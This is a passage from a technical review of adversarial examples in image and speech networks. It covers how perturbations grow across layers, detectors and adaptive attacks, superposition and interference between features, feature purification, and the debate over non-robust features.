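As a control, the researchers used Gaussian noise at five levels of severity. In the normally trained network, the ratio for noise peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly and then rose continually through the remaining layers. Late growth is therefore not specific to adversarial perturbations. The adversarial curve has no early peak, and the researchers attribute the peak for noise to early layers that detect fine detail and respond strongly to noise.

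In attacks aimed at ten different target classes, the lists of most affected channels were very similar across targets in the early layers but differed a lot in the late layers. Whatever steers the network towards one target must already be present in the early layers, in how the affected channels change if not in which channels they are. The similar early lists therefore don't show that the early disturbance is generic and that only the late layers turn it into evidence for a particular class.

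### Growth concentrated in a few steps

The largest set of measurements comes from Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*. They proposed that an adversarial deviation does not grow evenly but makes one or a few large jumps, and they tested this on four networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-13) and three image collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). They divided each network into seven or eight transitions between successive stages, from the input to the logits. For a clean image x and an altered version x', the size of the deviation after stage k is

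d_k = ‖z_k(x') − z_k(x)‖² / D_k

where z_k is the representation after that stage and D_k is the number of values in it. The amplification ratio compares neighbouring stages:

A_k = d_{k+1} / (d_k + 0.0001)

The small constant prevents division by zero. Because d_k uses squared distances, a deviation whose typical size per entry doubles has an amplification ratio of about 4.

Some transitions enlarge every kind of change, so the ratios need a baseline for comparison. To get one, the researchers applied three harmless alterations to clean images: random crops, horizontal flips and random noise. For each transition, they set a benign reference bound at the mean of the resulting ratios plus three standard deviations. They then attacked the images with the one-step gradient attack, the projected gradient descent attack, the Carlini–Wagner attack (which reduces the margin directly) and AutoAttack,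 a standard combination of several attacks. The budget was 8 on the 0–255 scale.

On average, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the bound at one or more transitions, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered images. The largest ratio made up 70% of the sum of all ratios. The table breaks down the results, with the two networks in each family ordered by depth.

| Images | Networks | Attacked images over the bound | Share of the largest ratio | Most common place of the largest ratio |
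|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, -34 | 98%, 90% | 90%, 76% | Final hidden representation to logits |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11, -13 | 96%, 97% | 67%, 63% | Final hidden representation to logits |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, -34 | 83%, 84% | 60%, 51% | Third to fourth residual stage |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11, -13 | 82%, 84% | 80%, 78% | Fourth to fifth stage |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18, -34 | 85%, 86% | 76%, 71% | Third to fourth residual stage |
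| ImageNet | VGG-11, -13 | 84%, 82% | 53%, 78% | Input to first stage |

The comparison with the benign bound is the strongest part of this evidence. It holds across all twelve combinations of network and data, and it avoids the problem of scale because rescaling a layer changes the measured ratios and the bound by practically the same factor. The comparison is less fair for flips and crops, which change the pixels far more than an adversarial perturbation does, because a change that is already large has less room to grow. Random noise is a fairer comparison, and it also rarely exceeded the bound. No harmless alteration, including noise, did so in more than 9% of cases for any network.

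Attacks do not always produce an unusually large jump. It appeared in nearly all images from the projected gradient descent attack and 94% of those from the one-step attack, but in only 80% of those from AutoAttack and 76% of those from Carlini–Wagner. These rates cover all the generated images, so some of the images without a jump may come from attacks that failed.

The 70% figure warrants more caution because summing squared ratios gives disproportionate weight to a single large value. If the typical deviation doubles at seven transitions and grows fivefold at an eighth, the amplification ratios are seven 4s and a 25, and the largest makes up 47% of the sum. But growth multiplies from stage to stage, so the deviation grows 640-fold in total and would still grow 128-fold without the largest jump. On a logarithmic scale, where the stages' contributions add up, that jump accounts for only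 about a quarter of the growth.

Unlike the comparison with the bound, the share also depends on the arbitrary scale of each representation. If all eight ratios are 4, each makes up 12.5% of the sum. Making one representation ten times as large, and compensating in the next layer, changes one ratio to 400 and the next to 0.04. The largest share rises to 94%, although the network still computes the same function. Training and normalisation layers probably prevent such extremes in real networks, but their stages may still differ in scale. The summary results also give this share only for attacked images, and harmless alterations might produce a similar concentration.

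The location of the largest jump has the same weakness, and for CIFAR-10 the small number of classes can also inflate the ratio at the last step. A standard ResNet-18 has 512 values in its final hidden representation and one logit per class. d_k divides by the number of values, so a constant total squared deviation across this step gives a ratio of about 51 with ten classes, 5 with a hundred and 0.5 with a thousand. The largest ratio occurs at the last step in all four CIFAR-10 networks and in none of the others, a pattern this arithmetic favours. The location is therefore weak evidence for a fault in the final layer. Similarly, the large first jump in the ImageNet VGG networks does not establish that the fault lies in their early layers.

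### A detector built on the jumps

Computing the amplification ratio requires both the clean and the perturbed image, but a system under attack has only the perturbed one, so Yun and colleagues built a detector that uses indirect signs of the same pattern. Its "recovery test" uses small auxiliary networks, trained on clean images, to reconstruct the representations of earlier layers from the final hidden representation. If a perturbation has disturbed the usual relation between layers, the reconstruction should fail. The test's score is high when the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. A "logit-layer test" covers the last step by applying slight, learned transformations to the image and measuring whether the output changes unusually strongly compared with the hidden layers. The detector calibrates both scores on clean images, then combines them.

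The detector worked very well against attacks that were not designed to evade it. The performance measure is the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, where 50% is chance. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, the combined score reached 99.85% for the one-step attack, 99.99% for AutoAttack and 95.95% for Square, an attack that uses only the network's outputs. On ImageNet with a DenseNet-121, results ranged from 91% to 99.99%.

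An adaptive attack fooled the classifier and the detector together on more than three quarters of the images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. The attack used projected gradient descent, again with a budget of 8, to cause a misclassification while keeping the detector's score low. The researchers set the detector to raise a false alarm on 5% of clean images. Robust accuracy, which here also counts an attack as defeated if the detector catches it, was between 20.7% and 23.4%, depending on the weight given to each objective. Allowing false alarms on half of all clean images raised it to 69–75%.

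For 1,000 perturbed images, Yun and colleagues compared the direction that most increases the classification error with the direction that most reduces the recovery score. The two directions were at least partly opposed for 99.8% of the images. Locally, an attacker therefore has to trade fooling the classifier against evading the detector, but the perturbation budget is large enough to achieve both in most cases. Combining the detector with an adversarially trained classifier left attackers much less room to do both, and robust accuracy stayed above 93% under a 50-step attack at the 5% false-alarm rate. The researchers list stronger attacks on the detector as an open task.

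The adaptive result suggests that misclassification does not require large inconsistencies between layers, since attacks could often remove their traces. However, the detector measures reconstruction errors, so a perturbation may evade it while its amplification ratio is still high. Similar traces also appear in images that have not been attacked. With the threshold set on ordinary clean images, the detector raised false alarms on 35% of images with strong Gaussian noise and 79% of heavily pixelated ones. Recalibrating it on images of the same kind brought both rates back to about 5%.

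### Vision transformers

The networks discussed so far are all convolutional. A vision transformer represents each image patch as a list of numbers, called a token, and the tokens exchange information through attention. An additional class token collects information from the patches, which the classifier uses to predict the label. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) tracked perturbations through ViT-B, a 12-layer transformer trained on ImageNet. For each of 500 images from 100 classes, they chose a random image from another class and searched for a small perturbation that would make the network's final representation of the first image match that of the second.

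They then measured the cosine similarity between the class tokens of the clean and perturbed images. It stayed high in layers 0 to 2, declined gradually in layers 3 to 8 and fell sharply in layers 9 to 11, where similarity to the target image rose. This growing divergence from the clean image resembles the rise that Liao and colleagues found in a convolutional network, but it is partly a result of the transformer's design. The class token starts with the same values for every image, so even two unrelated photographs have identical class tokens at the input. High similarity in the first layers is therefore weak evidence that those layers encode the image correctly.

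The patch tokens do not share this starting point, but they follow a similar course. In the early layers, 80–100% of them had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their clean counterparts. The divergence began mainly in the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, and in the last layers it was especially strong in the attention output. Similarity was higher after the residual connections, because these connections carry much of the original image forward.

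Islam and colleagues also counted "adversarial neurons", those that rank in the top 2% of their layer for the perturbed image but not for the clean one. They ranked neurons by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much each contributes to the output. In the later layers, adversarial neurons made up 60–70% of the top group, although the share dropped sharply at the very end. So by the late layers, the network's decision depends largely on different neurons, not just on changed activations in the usual ones.

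The attack directly targeted the final representation, which makes a late divergence more likely, and the measurements have no random-noise control. The researchers argue that the early layers already encode the decisive change in a latent form, despite the high similarity, and they do not take their curve as proof that the fault lies in the late layers.

### Speech models: the clearest signal in early layers

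Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in speech recognition, using a different measure. In *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, they examined WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, two 12-layer transformers that learn from unlabelled recordings before they learn to transcribe. They used 918 short recordings of read English, with three kinds of ordinary interference as controls (Gaussian noise, the babble of many voices and a second speaker). For the attacks, they ran 300 steps of projected gradient descent, either to change the final hidden representation as much as possible or to spoil the transcript.

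The study reports the strength of each disturbance as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At the input, a disturbance at 0 decibels is as large as the speech signal, one at 20 decibels is 10% as large, and one at 40 decibels is 1% as large. The attacks can be compared with babble and with the second speaker at equal ratios. The Gaussian noise had a fixed strength with an upper limit, so at 0 and 10 decibels it was weaker than the other disturbances and is a less useful control.

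At each layer, the researchers estimated local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how quickly the number of neighbouring representations grows with distance. Doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours on a flat sheet and 1,024 times as many in a ten-dimensional cloud. Representations of clean speech tend to occupy a region with few dimensions, and perturbations that scatter them in new directions raise the estimate.

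Strong babble and a loud second speaker raised the dimensionality considerably, as the attacks did. At 30 and 40 decibels, the values under ordinary interference moved back towards those of clean speech, particularly in the later layers, whereas under attack they more often stayed high in the early layers. The early layers also separated the attacks most clearly from the other disturbances. In WavLM at 30 decibels, both attacks raised the dimensionality by 2.2 on average across all layers, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for ordinary interference. The results for wav2vec 2.0 were less consistent. At 30 decibels, the attack on the transcript raised the average by only 0.27, less than babble (0.60) or a second speaker (0.96).

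Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues infer from the layer profiles that the distortion passes through the early representations and that deeper layers then partly absorb it. This is compatible with the growth of distances in image classifiers. If a perturbation moved all representations by the same large amount in the same direction, the distances between clean and perturbed representations would be large, but the dimensionality would not change. A slight scatter can raise the dimensionality sharply where the representations of clean speech lie close to a low-dimensional surface. One network could therefore show its clearest change in dimensionality in early layers and its largest displacement in late ones.

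The study weakens the inference, suggested by the distance curves, that a small early deviation leaves the early encoding practically intact. In these speech models, a perturbation of 3% of the signal visibly disturbed the arrangement of early representations. It is less clear how much that disturbance contributes to the errors. At 0 decibels, a second speaker raised WavLM's word error rate by 100 percentage points and the dimensionality by 4.6, whereas the attack on the final representation raised the error rate by 94 points and the dimensionality by 16.0.

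### Displacement and error

The size of a disturbance is also only loosely related to its effect in image classifiers. In Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained VGG-16, a perturbation budget of 8 produced a modest deviation ratio of 0.66 at the last convolution, lower than at the convolution before it, but the network still mislabelled 63% of the images.

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) compared accuracy under attack with the displacement of internal representations in 48 small networks for handwritten digits. Three networks had ordinary training, and 45 had adversarial training with one of three single-step attacks. The researchers embedded the last hidden layer's representations in three dimensions and measured how far each perturbation moved an image, relative to the typical distance between clean images.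 They report that accuracy and displacement can rank defences in opposite order. The networks that lost the least accuracy under the attack used in their training had the representations that moved the most.

Much of that reversal comes from unequal tests. The weak attack lowered an undefended network's accuracy by only 5.5 percentage points, whereas the one-step sign attack with the same nominal budget lowered it by 23.2 points. When all the networks were tested with the sign attack at the largest budget, accuracy loss and displacement ranked them in the same order. The undefended networks lost 85.6 points, with a displacement of 0.414. Those trained on the weak attack lost 72.1 points, with a displacement of 0.300, and those trained on the sign attack lost 32.6 points, with a displacement of 0.206. But the two measures did not shrink in proportion. Training on the weak attack reduced displacement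 by 28% and accuracy loss by only 16%, while training on the sign attack reduced them by 50% and 62% respectively.

Displacement is therefore a rough guide to error and an even rougher guide to its cause. Every good classifier has to enlarge some small differences, so growth from layer to layer is not in itself a malfunction. For example, a few pen strokes turn a 3 into an 8 and leave most of the pixels unchanged, but the logits have to change completely. A displacement curve for this pair would start low and climb towards the output, much like the curve for an adversarial image, even though the network would classify both digits correctly. The curves differ in meaning only because the strokes are genuine evidence for an 8. The size of the early deviation doesn't show whether an adversarial perturbation also contains evidence of some kind or merely excites directions that the later layers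 happen to enlarge. Determining that requires examining the deviation's content.

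## Why trained networks have directions of high gain

Every classifier needs some gain to tell its classes apart, but this can be less than an attacker needs. Suppose a photograph of a cat and the most similar photograph of a dog are a Euclidean distance of 10 apart, and the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog" has to fall from 2.5 to −2.5 between them. The average gain along the line joining them is then 0.5. A perturbation of a 32 × 32 colour image with a budget of 8 has a length of at most 1.74, so at this gain it could lower the difference in scores by at most 0.87, which is too little to change the label.

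An attacker needs a direction with a gain of at least 1.44 to change the label. The gain the task requires is therefore harmless in this example. Gain becomes a weakness when the network responds more steeply than the distance between the classes requires, or when it responds strongly to changes that hardly distinguish the classes.

### Distances within and between classes

Ordinary training rewards a correct final score and puts no direct constraint on the hidden layers. Two pictures of cats can end up far apart in a hidden layer, as long as the last layer still gives both the right label. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, trace the excess gain to this freedom and propose a training method that removes it. They train one layer at a time, with all earlier layers frozen. Part of each layer's loss is

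| d_F / d_B − α |

Here d_F measures the squared distances between representations of images from different classes, d_B does the same for images from the same class, and α is a target ratio slightly above 1. The rest of the loss comes from a temporary classifier with random, fixed weights. In a small network for the digits 0 and 1, α was 1.1, so representations of different digits only had to be about 5% further apart than representations of the same digit.

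Ren and colleagues' main networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units and classified handwritten digits or greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Under the one-step sign attack and under Gaussian noise, accuracy fell more slowly when they read the class from a deeper layer. A comparable network trained end to end was not robust, which they attribute to its representations keeping more of their variance in minor directions. If this explanation is right, perturbations grow with depth because of the training method, and a network that pulls each class together at every layer should become more robust with depth.

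The one-step attack is a weak test of that prediction because the outputs of the units in these networks flatten out for large inputs, which can leave little gradient for a single step to follow. The explanation is also incomplete. The loss uses distances between real images, but adversarial perturbations tend to point in directions in which real images rarely differ. Pulling real images together does not directly limit the gain in those directions.

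### Superposition and interference

Another explanation is based on the limited number of features that a layer can represent without overlap. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear, and it often corresponds to a direction in a layer's representation. A layer with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can store more features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, in which activating one feature slightly changes the readings of those it overlaps with. Interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

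Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in small networks that compress a list of features x and then try to recover it:

x' = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)

The matrix W maps the features into fewer dimensions, and its transpose Wᵀ maps them back. Without superposition, the row of WᵀW that recovers the first feature is (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, it is roughly (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small overlap. The network learns a negative bias b, which slightly lowers every recovered value so that ReLU removes weak interference.

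Suppose a layer stores 200 features in 100 dimensions. One of them, "dog snout", overlaps with 100 others by +0.1 or −0.1 and is perpendicular to the rest. Its bias is −0.25. A picture of a cat fully activates three of the overlapping features, two with positive overlap and one with negative. The interference is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the bias lowers the reading to −0.15, so ReLU outputs zero.

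An attacker changes each of the 100 overlapping features by 0.05, up where the overlap is positive and down where it is negative. Each change adds 0.005 to the reading, and together they add 0.5. The reading becomes 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.35, so the layer's output indicates a dog snout. If the attacker had changed only the snout feature by 0.05, the output would have stayed at zero. The bias works on ordinary inputs because they activate few features, with overlaps of mixed sign, whereas the attack changes many features and makes every contribution positive.

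The size of the effect depends on how the perturbation budget is defined. If no feature may change by more than 0.05, the 100 overlaps raise the largest possible shift from 0.05 to 0.55, an 11-fold increase. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, they raise the gain only from 1 to √(1 + 100 × 0.1²), or about 1.41. More generally, if n features of equal length are spread evenly across m dimensions, the gain for reading any one of them is √(n/m). Squared error should then rise in proportion to n/m, the number of features per dimension.

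Elhage and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they limited perturbations to 10% of the average input length, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from superposition, since other theories explain adversarial examples without it.

### Interventions in small models

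Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, and perhaps the main one. Using the same kind of toy model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, they varied superposition to test its effect on robustness, and vice versa.

Gorton and Lewis first varied the amount of superposition and measured robustness. They trained 30 models on data that ranged from inputs with every feature present to inputs with about one feature in ten. As the data became sparser, the models packed more features into each dimension and gradient attacks did more damage. However, vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions along one dimension. Sparser data could also affect robustness for other reasons, but Gorton and Lewis expect that bias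 to work against their result, because inputs with fewer active features leave fewer ReLU units open to an attack.

Gorton and Lewis then changed robustness and measured superposition. Adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and perturbed inputs lowered the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. In the two models they compared in detail, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the non-robust model. Many adversarially trained models were also more robust than their remaining superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some patterns of overlap reduce robustness more than others, so counting features per dimension misses part of the effect.

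In the earlier experiments by Elhage and colleagues, adversarial training also reduced superposition, but eliminating it took perturbations 80% as long as the input. Superposition lets a small network store more, so removing the overlaps loses some of that capacity.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, moved from recovering features to classifying them. Their toy networks compress the evidence for k classes into m dimensions and then compute one score per class. For an attack from class s to class t, the most effective perturbation of a given length is proportional to

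W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where W_e is the compressing matrix and w_s and w_t are the directions from which the network reads the two scores. The perturbations found by projected gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. That agreement is less telling than it looks. In a linear network, the formula is simply the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and a gradient attack should follow it whether or not the features overlap.

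Varying the number of classes per dimension gave the more informative result. The table shows the percentage of inputs that the toy networks still classified correctly under attack.

| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Five dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

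When every class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempted attacks changed the prediction without also changing the true class. Superposition is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is necessary. The random networks of Bartlett and colleagues have adversarial examples without having learned any features, which suggests that superposition is not necessary.

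### Tests in image classifiers

Real networks are harder to test because nobody knows their full list of features. Gorton and Lewis could not manipulate superposition in these networks, so they measured it indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate a layer's representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. More superposition should make this approximation worse. In ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the approximation was better for more robust networks when the autoencoders used the same number of dictionary entries per image. This fits their account, but a representation that used fewer dimensions would also be easier to approximate, whether or not its features overlapped.

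They also counted the active dictionary entries for clean and attacked images. The table gives the ratio of the attacked count to the clean count at successive stages of ResNet-18.

| Stage | One-step attack | Projected gradient descent attack |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Residual stage 1 | 1.29 | 1.28 |
| Residual stage 2 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Residual stage 3 | 1.03 | 1.39 |
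| Residual stage 4 | 1.02 | 2.79 |

Gorton and Lewis expect interference to compound with depth, because false activations in one layer become inputs to the next, where they can again add up through overlapping features. The results for the iterative attack fit this, with a slight excess of features in the early stages and a large one at the end. The one-step attack shows the reverse, an early excess that fades. Gorton and Lewis attribute the difference to the greater strength of the iterative attack. The fading would count against their account if the one-step attack often fooled the network, since errors would then not require many extra features in the last stage.

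The attack's focus on the output could also explain the large final ratio, as it could for the displacement curves. A dictionary fitted to ordinary representations may need more entries to describe strongly displaced ones. Testing images with random displacements of the same size in the last stage would help separate the two explanations.

Stevinson and colleagues controlled superposition in one part of a real classifier. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final scores of a 12-layer vision transformer and trained the whole network on CIFAR-10. The ten class directions have to overlap heavily when this layer has two dimensions, while ten dimensions leave room for all of them. The attack had a budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale. "Predicted side effects" is the correlation between the perturbation's actual effect on the other eight classes' scores and the effect predicted from the overlaps.

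| Dimensions | Average overlap | Predicted side effects | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

When the overlaps are large, they predict very well which other scores an attack disturbs. An attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car, for example, also raises the score for "ship" and lowers the score for "horse". But reducing the average overlap by a factor of five hardly made the network more robust, and accuracy under attack fell from 20% to 15% of clean accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability is not just a side effect of low capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose along with clean accuracy. The figures also show that overlap between the final class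 directions cannot be the main source of this network's vulnerability, though superposition in the earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, could be.

In a preliminary test, the same group examined those earlier layers in a pretrained vision transformer. They took images on which an attack had succeeded and replaced the representation at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's approximation of it. This restored the correct label for only 1–2% of the images at layers 2, 5 and 8, and for 11% at layer 11, where it also spoiled 14% of predictions on clean images. The part of the deviation that causes the wrong label therefore mostly survives when the representation is rebuilt from features learned on ordinary images, even at layer 2. This would be expected if the attack works through the network's own features from early on, but it could also mean that a small remainder of the deviation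 got through and later layers amplified it.

### Adversarial training does not always reduce superposition

If overlapping features were the main weakness, adversarial training should reduce superposition everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with a more direct measure. They take the share p_i of a layer's total activation that goes to each dictionary feature and compute the number of effective features:

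F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Four features with equal shares count as 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition.

The prediction failed. Adversarial training increased the number of effective features by up to 100% in small networks with a simple two-class task, but cut it by up to 60% with ten classes. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, and that only a network short of capacity has to prune them. Their data contain exceptions, such as cases where mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them.

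In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training removed up to half of the effective features in the early layers, left the number in the middle layers about the same and increased the number in the deep layers up to fourfold. When the network was a quarter as wide, the increase in the deep layers disappeared and the reduction in the early layers was smaller. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the early layers, which process low-level patterns, are easy to exploit with small perturbations, and that the later layers can safely represent more features. Their explanation places the weakness in the early layers, whereas Gorton and Lewis measured a large ratio at the end of the network.

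The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet, a much harder task than CIFAR-10, and Bereska and colleagues would expect features to disappear on a harder task. The effective number of features also doesn't measure how they overlap, so a layer could gain features and still become more robust if they were arranged so that their interference rarely affected the decision. Bereska and colleagues add that the count depends on the autoencoder, which makes comparisons more reliable than absolute values, and that they have not established a causal link between superposition and robustness.

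### Faint mixtures in the weights

Interference can also arise when there is plenty of room. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, study inputs built from d perpendicular features, of which only about k are present at a time. The label depends on a weighted sum of all the features. They prove that ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network on such data gives nearly perfect accuracy on clean inputs and almost none under small perturbations, even with unlimited data and very long training. The reason lies in the weights of the hidden neurons, which *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) summarises as

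w_i = Θ(1) · M_j + Σ Θ(k/d) · M_j'

Each neuron responds strongly to one feature, M_j, and very weakly to all the others, M_j'. Allen-Zhu and Li call the weak part a dense mixture. It builds up because every feature is slightly correlated with the label, so each training step adds a little of every feature to each neuron.

With d = 10,000 and k = 30, each weak weight is about 0.003. A clean input of length 1 contains about 30 features, and the mixture changes the neuron's input by roughly 0.003, which is negligible. A perturbation of length 0.1 that follows the mixture changes each feature by 0.001, but the 10,000 small contributions add up to 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, ten times the effect of the clean input. It also pushes the neurons jointly towards the wrong label. The theorem leaves out constants, so these numbers only illustrate the scaling. The harmful direction depends on the data, not on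 the network's random starting weights, so the same perturbation fools independently trained networks.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training removes most of the mixture and leaves the main part of each neuron's weights nearly unchanged, a process they call purification. Their experiments on deeper networks agree. A ResNet-34 trained normally on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy above 80% and a robust accuracy of zero. Adversarial training then raised its robust accuracy above 42% and lowered its clean accuracy to a little over 65%, while most of its filters stayed close to their earlier weights. A small change in the weights can therefore greatly change the gain in the directions that an attacker uses.

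The theorem needs only one hidden layer, so the deviation need not grow over many layers, although mixtures in successive layers could compound. The perturbation resembles both evidence and interference, because each feature it changes does predict the label, but a change of 0.001 is far too small to indicate that the feature is present. Features that are present have a size of at least 1/√k, or about 0.18 in this example. A first layer whose neurons each responded to one feature and ignored anything below about 0.09 would therefore remove the perturbation.

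## The debate over non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations often contain patterns that help to classify ordinary images, even though the perturbations look like noise to people. They say that image collections contain many of these non-robust features, which people cannot see, and that ordinary training rewards a network for using them. Their argument is the main version of the encoding account.

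### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero, where E stands for the average over the data. It is γ-robustly useful if its correlation with the label survives the worst allowed perturbation δ of each image:

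E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

for some γ above zero. A useful, non-robust feature has a clearly positive correlation with the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can make that correlation negative.

Suppose two measurements help tell cats (+1) from dogs (−1) in photographs with pixel values from 0 to 1. The first is the strength of a faint, fine-grained pattern, averaged over 2,500 pixel values. It is about 0.01 in cats and −0.01 in dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.004 within each class. The second is the brightness of a large region, relative to the overall average. It is about 0.15 in cats and −0.15 in dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each class. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 0.03, or about 8 on the 0–255 scale.

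| | Faint pattern | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when used alone | 99% | 77% |
| Correlation with the label | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Largest reduction by the attacker | 2.79 | 0.12 |
| Correlation under attack | −1.86 | 0.48 |

The attacker changes the pattern in a cat picture from 0.01 to −0.02, twice the typical value for a dog. (The "correlation" can fall below −1 because the attack moves images outside the range used for scaling.) The brightness barely changes, so it remains a robust feature, although it predicts the label less well.

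*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that, for a feature that is a weighted sum of pixel values, the correlation under attack equals the ordinary correlation minus the budget times the feature's sensitivity. Goh also found a weakness in the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a brittle one that predicts nothing can produce a feature that meets the definition. Interference between features in superposition could create such a mixture. The definition therefore covers both a brittle signal in the data and a robust signal that the network extracts poorly, and only experiments can distinguish the two.

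### Training on images without non-robust features

In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. They started with an adversarially trained network, which should rely mainly on robust features, and used its representation just before the final scores. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked another image at random and altered it over 1,000 gradient steps until its representation closely matched the first image's. They then gave the altered image the first image's label.

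Features that the robust network uses should predict the label in this new set about as well as before. Other features should mostly reflect the random starting image, which is unrelated to the label. The researchers trained a new network on the altered images with standard training. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the representation of a normally trained network. The table gives accuracy on the original test images, with perturbation budgets given as Euclidean lengths.

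| Training images | Training method | Clean | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Matched to the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Matched to the normal network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the "robustified" images produced a network with some robustness. The architecture and training procedure were of the same kind as for the vulnerable networks, so they cannot be the whole cause of vulnerability, and the training data must also influence it. But the new network was much less robust than the adversarially trained one, and the budgets in the table are small. A budget that lets each pixel value change by up to 8 allows perturbations about 3.5 times as long as the larger budget in the table.

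### Training on perturbed images with the attack's labels

The second experiment tests the perturbations themselves. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image and ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent to make a normally trained network assign the image to that class. They limited the perturbation to a Euclidean length of 0.5, so a perturbed dog still looked like a dog. They then labelled each image with its target class, which to a person looks like the wrong label, and trained a new network from scratch only on these images.

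They chose the targets in two ways. In the random version, each image gets a random target, so its visible content is almost unrelated to its new label. In the shifted version, each class has a fixed target, such as "frog" for all dogs. The visible content then predicts the new label perfectly, but a network that relied on it would classify ordinary dogs as frogs.

In both versions, the new network learned to classify ordinary, correctly labelled test images. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, its accuracy was 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with shifted targets. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the accuracies were 87.9% and 64.4%.

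To reach 43.7% in the shifted version, the new network must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in ordinary images of the target classes. These results are hard to explain if the perturbations are meaningless noise. Suppose the attacked network responded strongly to a pattern that has no connection with dogs or frogs in ordinary pictures. The attack would add that pattern to the training images, and the new network would learn to associate it with "frog". But ordinary pictures of frogs would not contain the pattern, so the new network would do no better than chance on them.

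The same idea could explain why adversarial examples often fool networks other than the one they were made for, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted set and found that the ones that learned more from it were also easier to fool with attacks made for the original network.

### Leakage and learning from wrong labels

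The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment on the paper and repeat its experiments. Two commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the relabelling results, as Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) recount in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Since then, researchers have mainly debated what the results mean.

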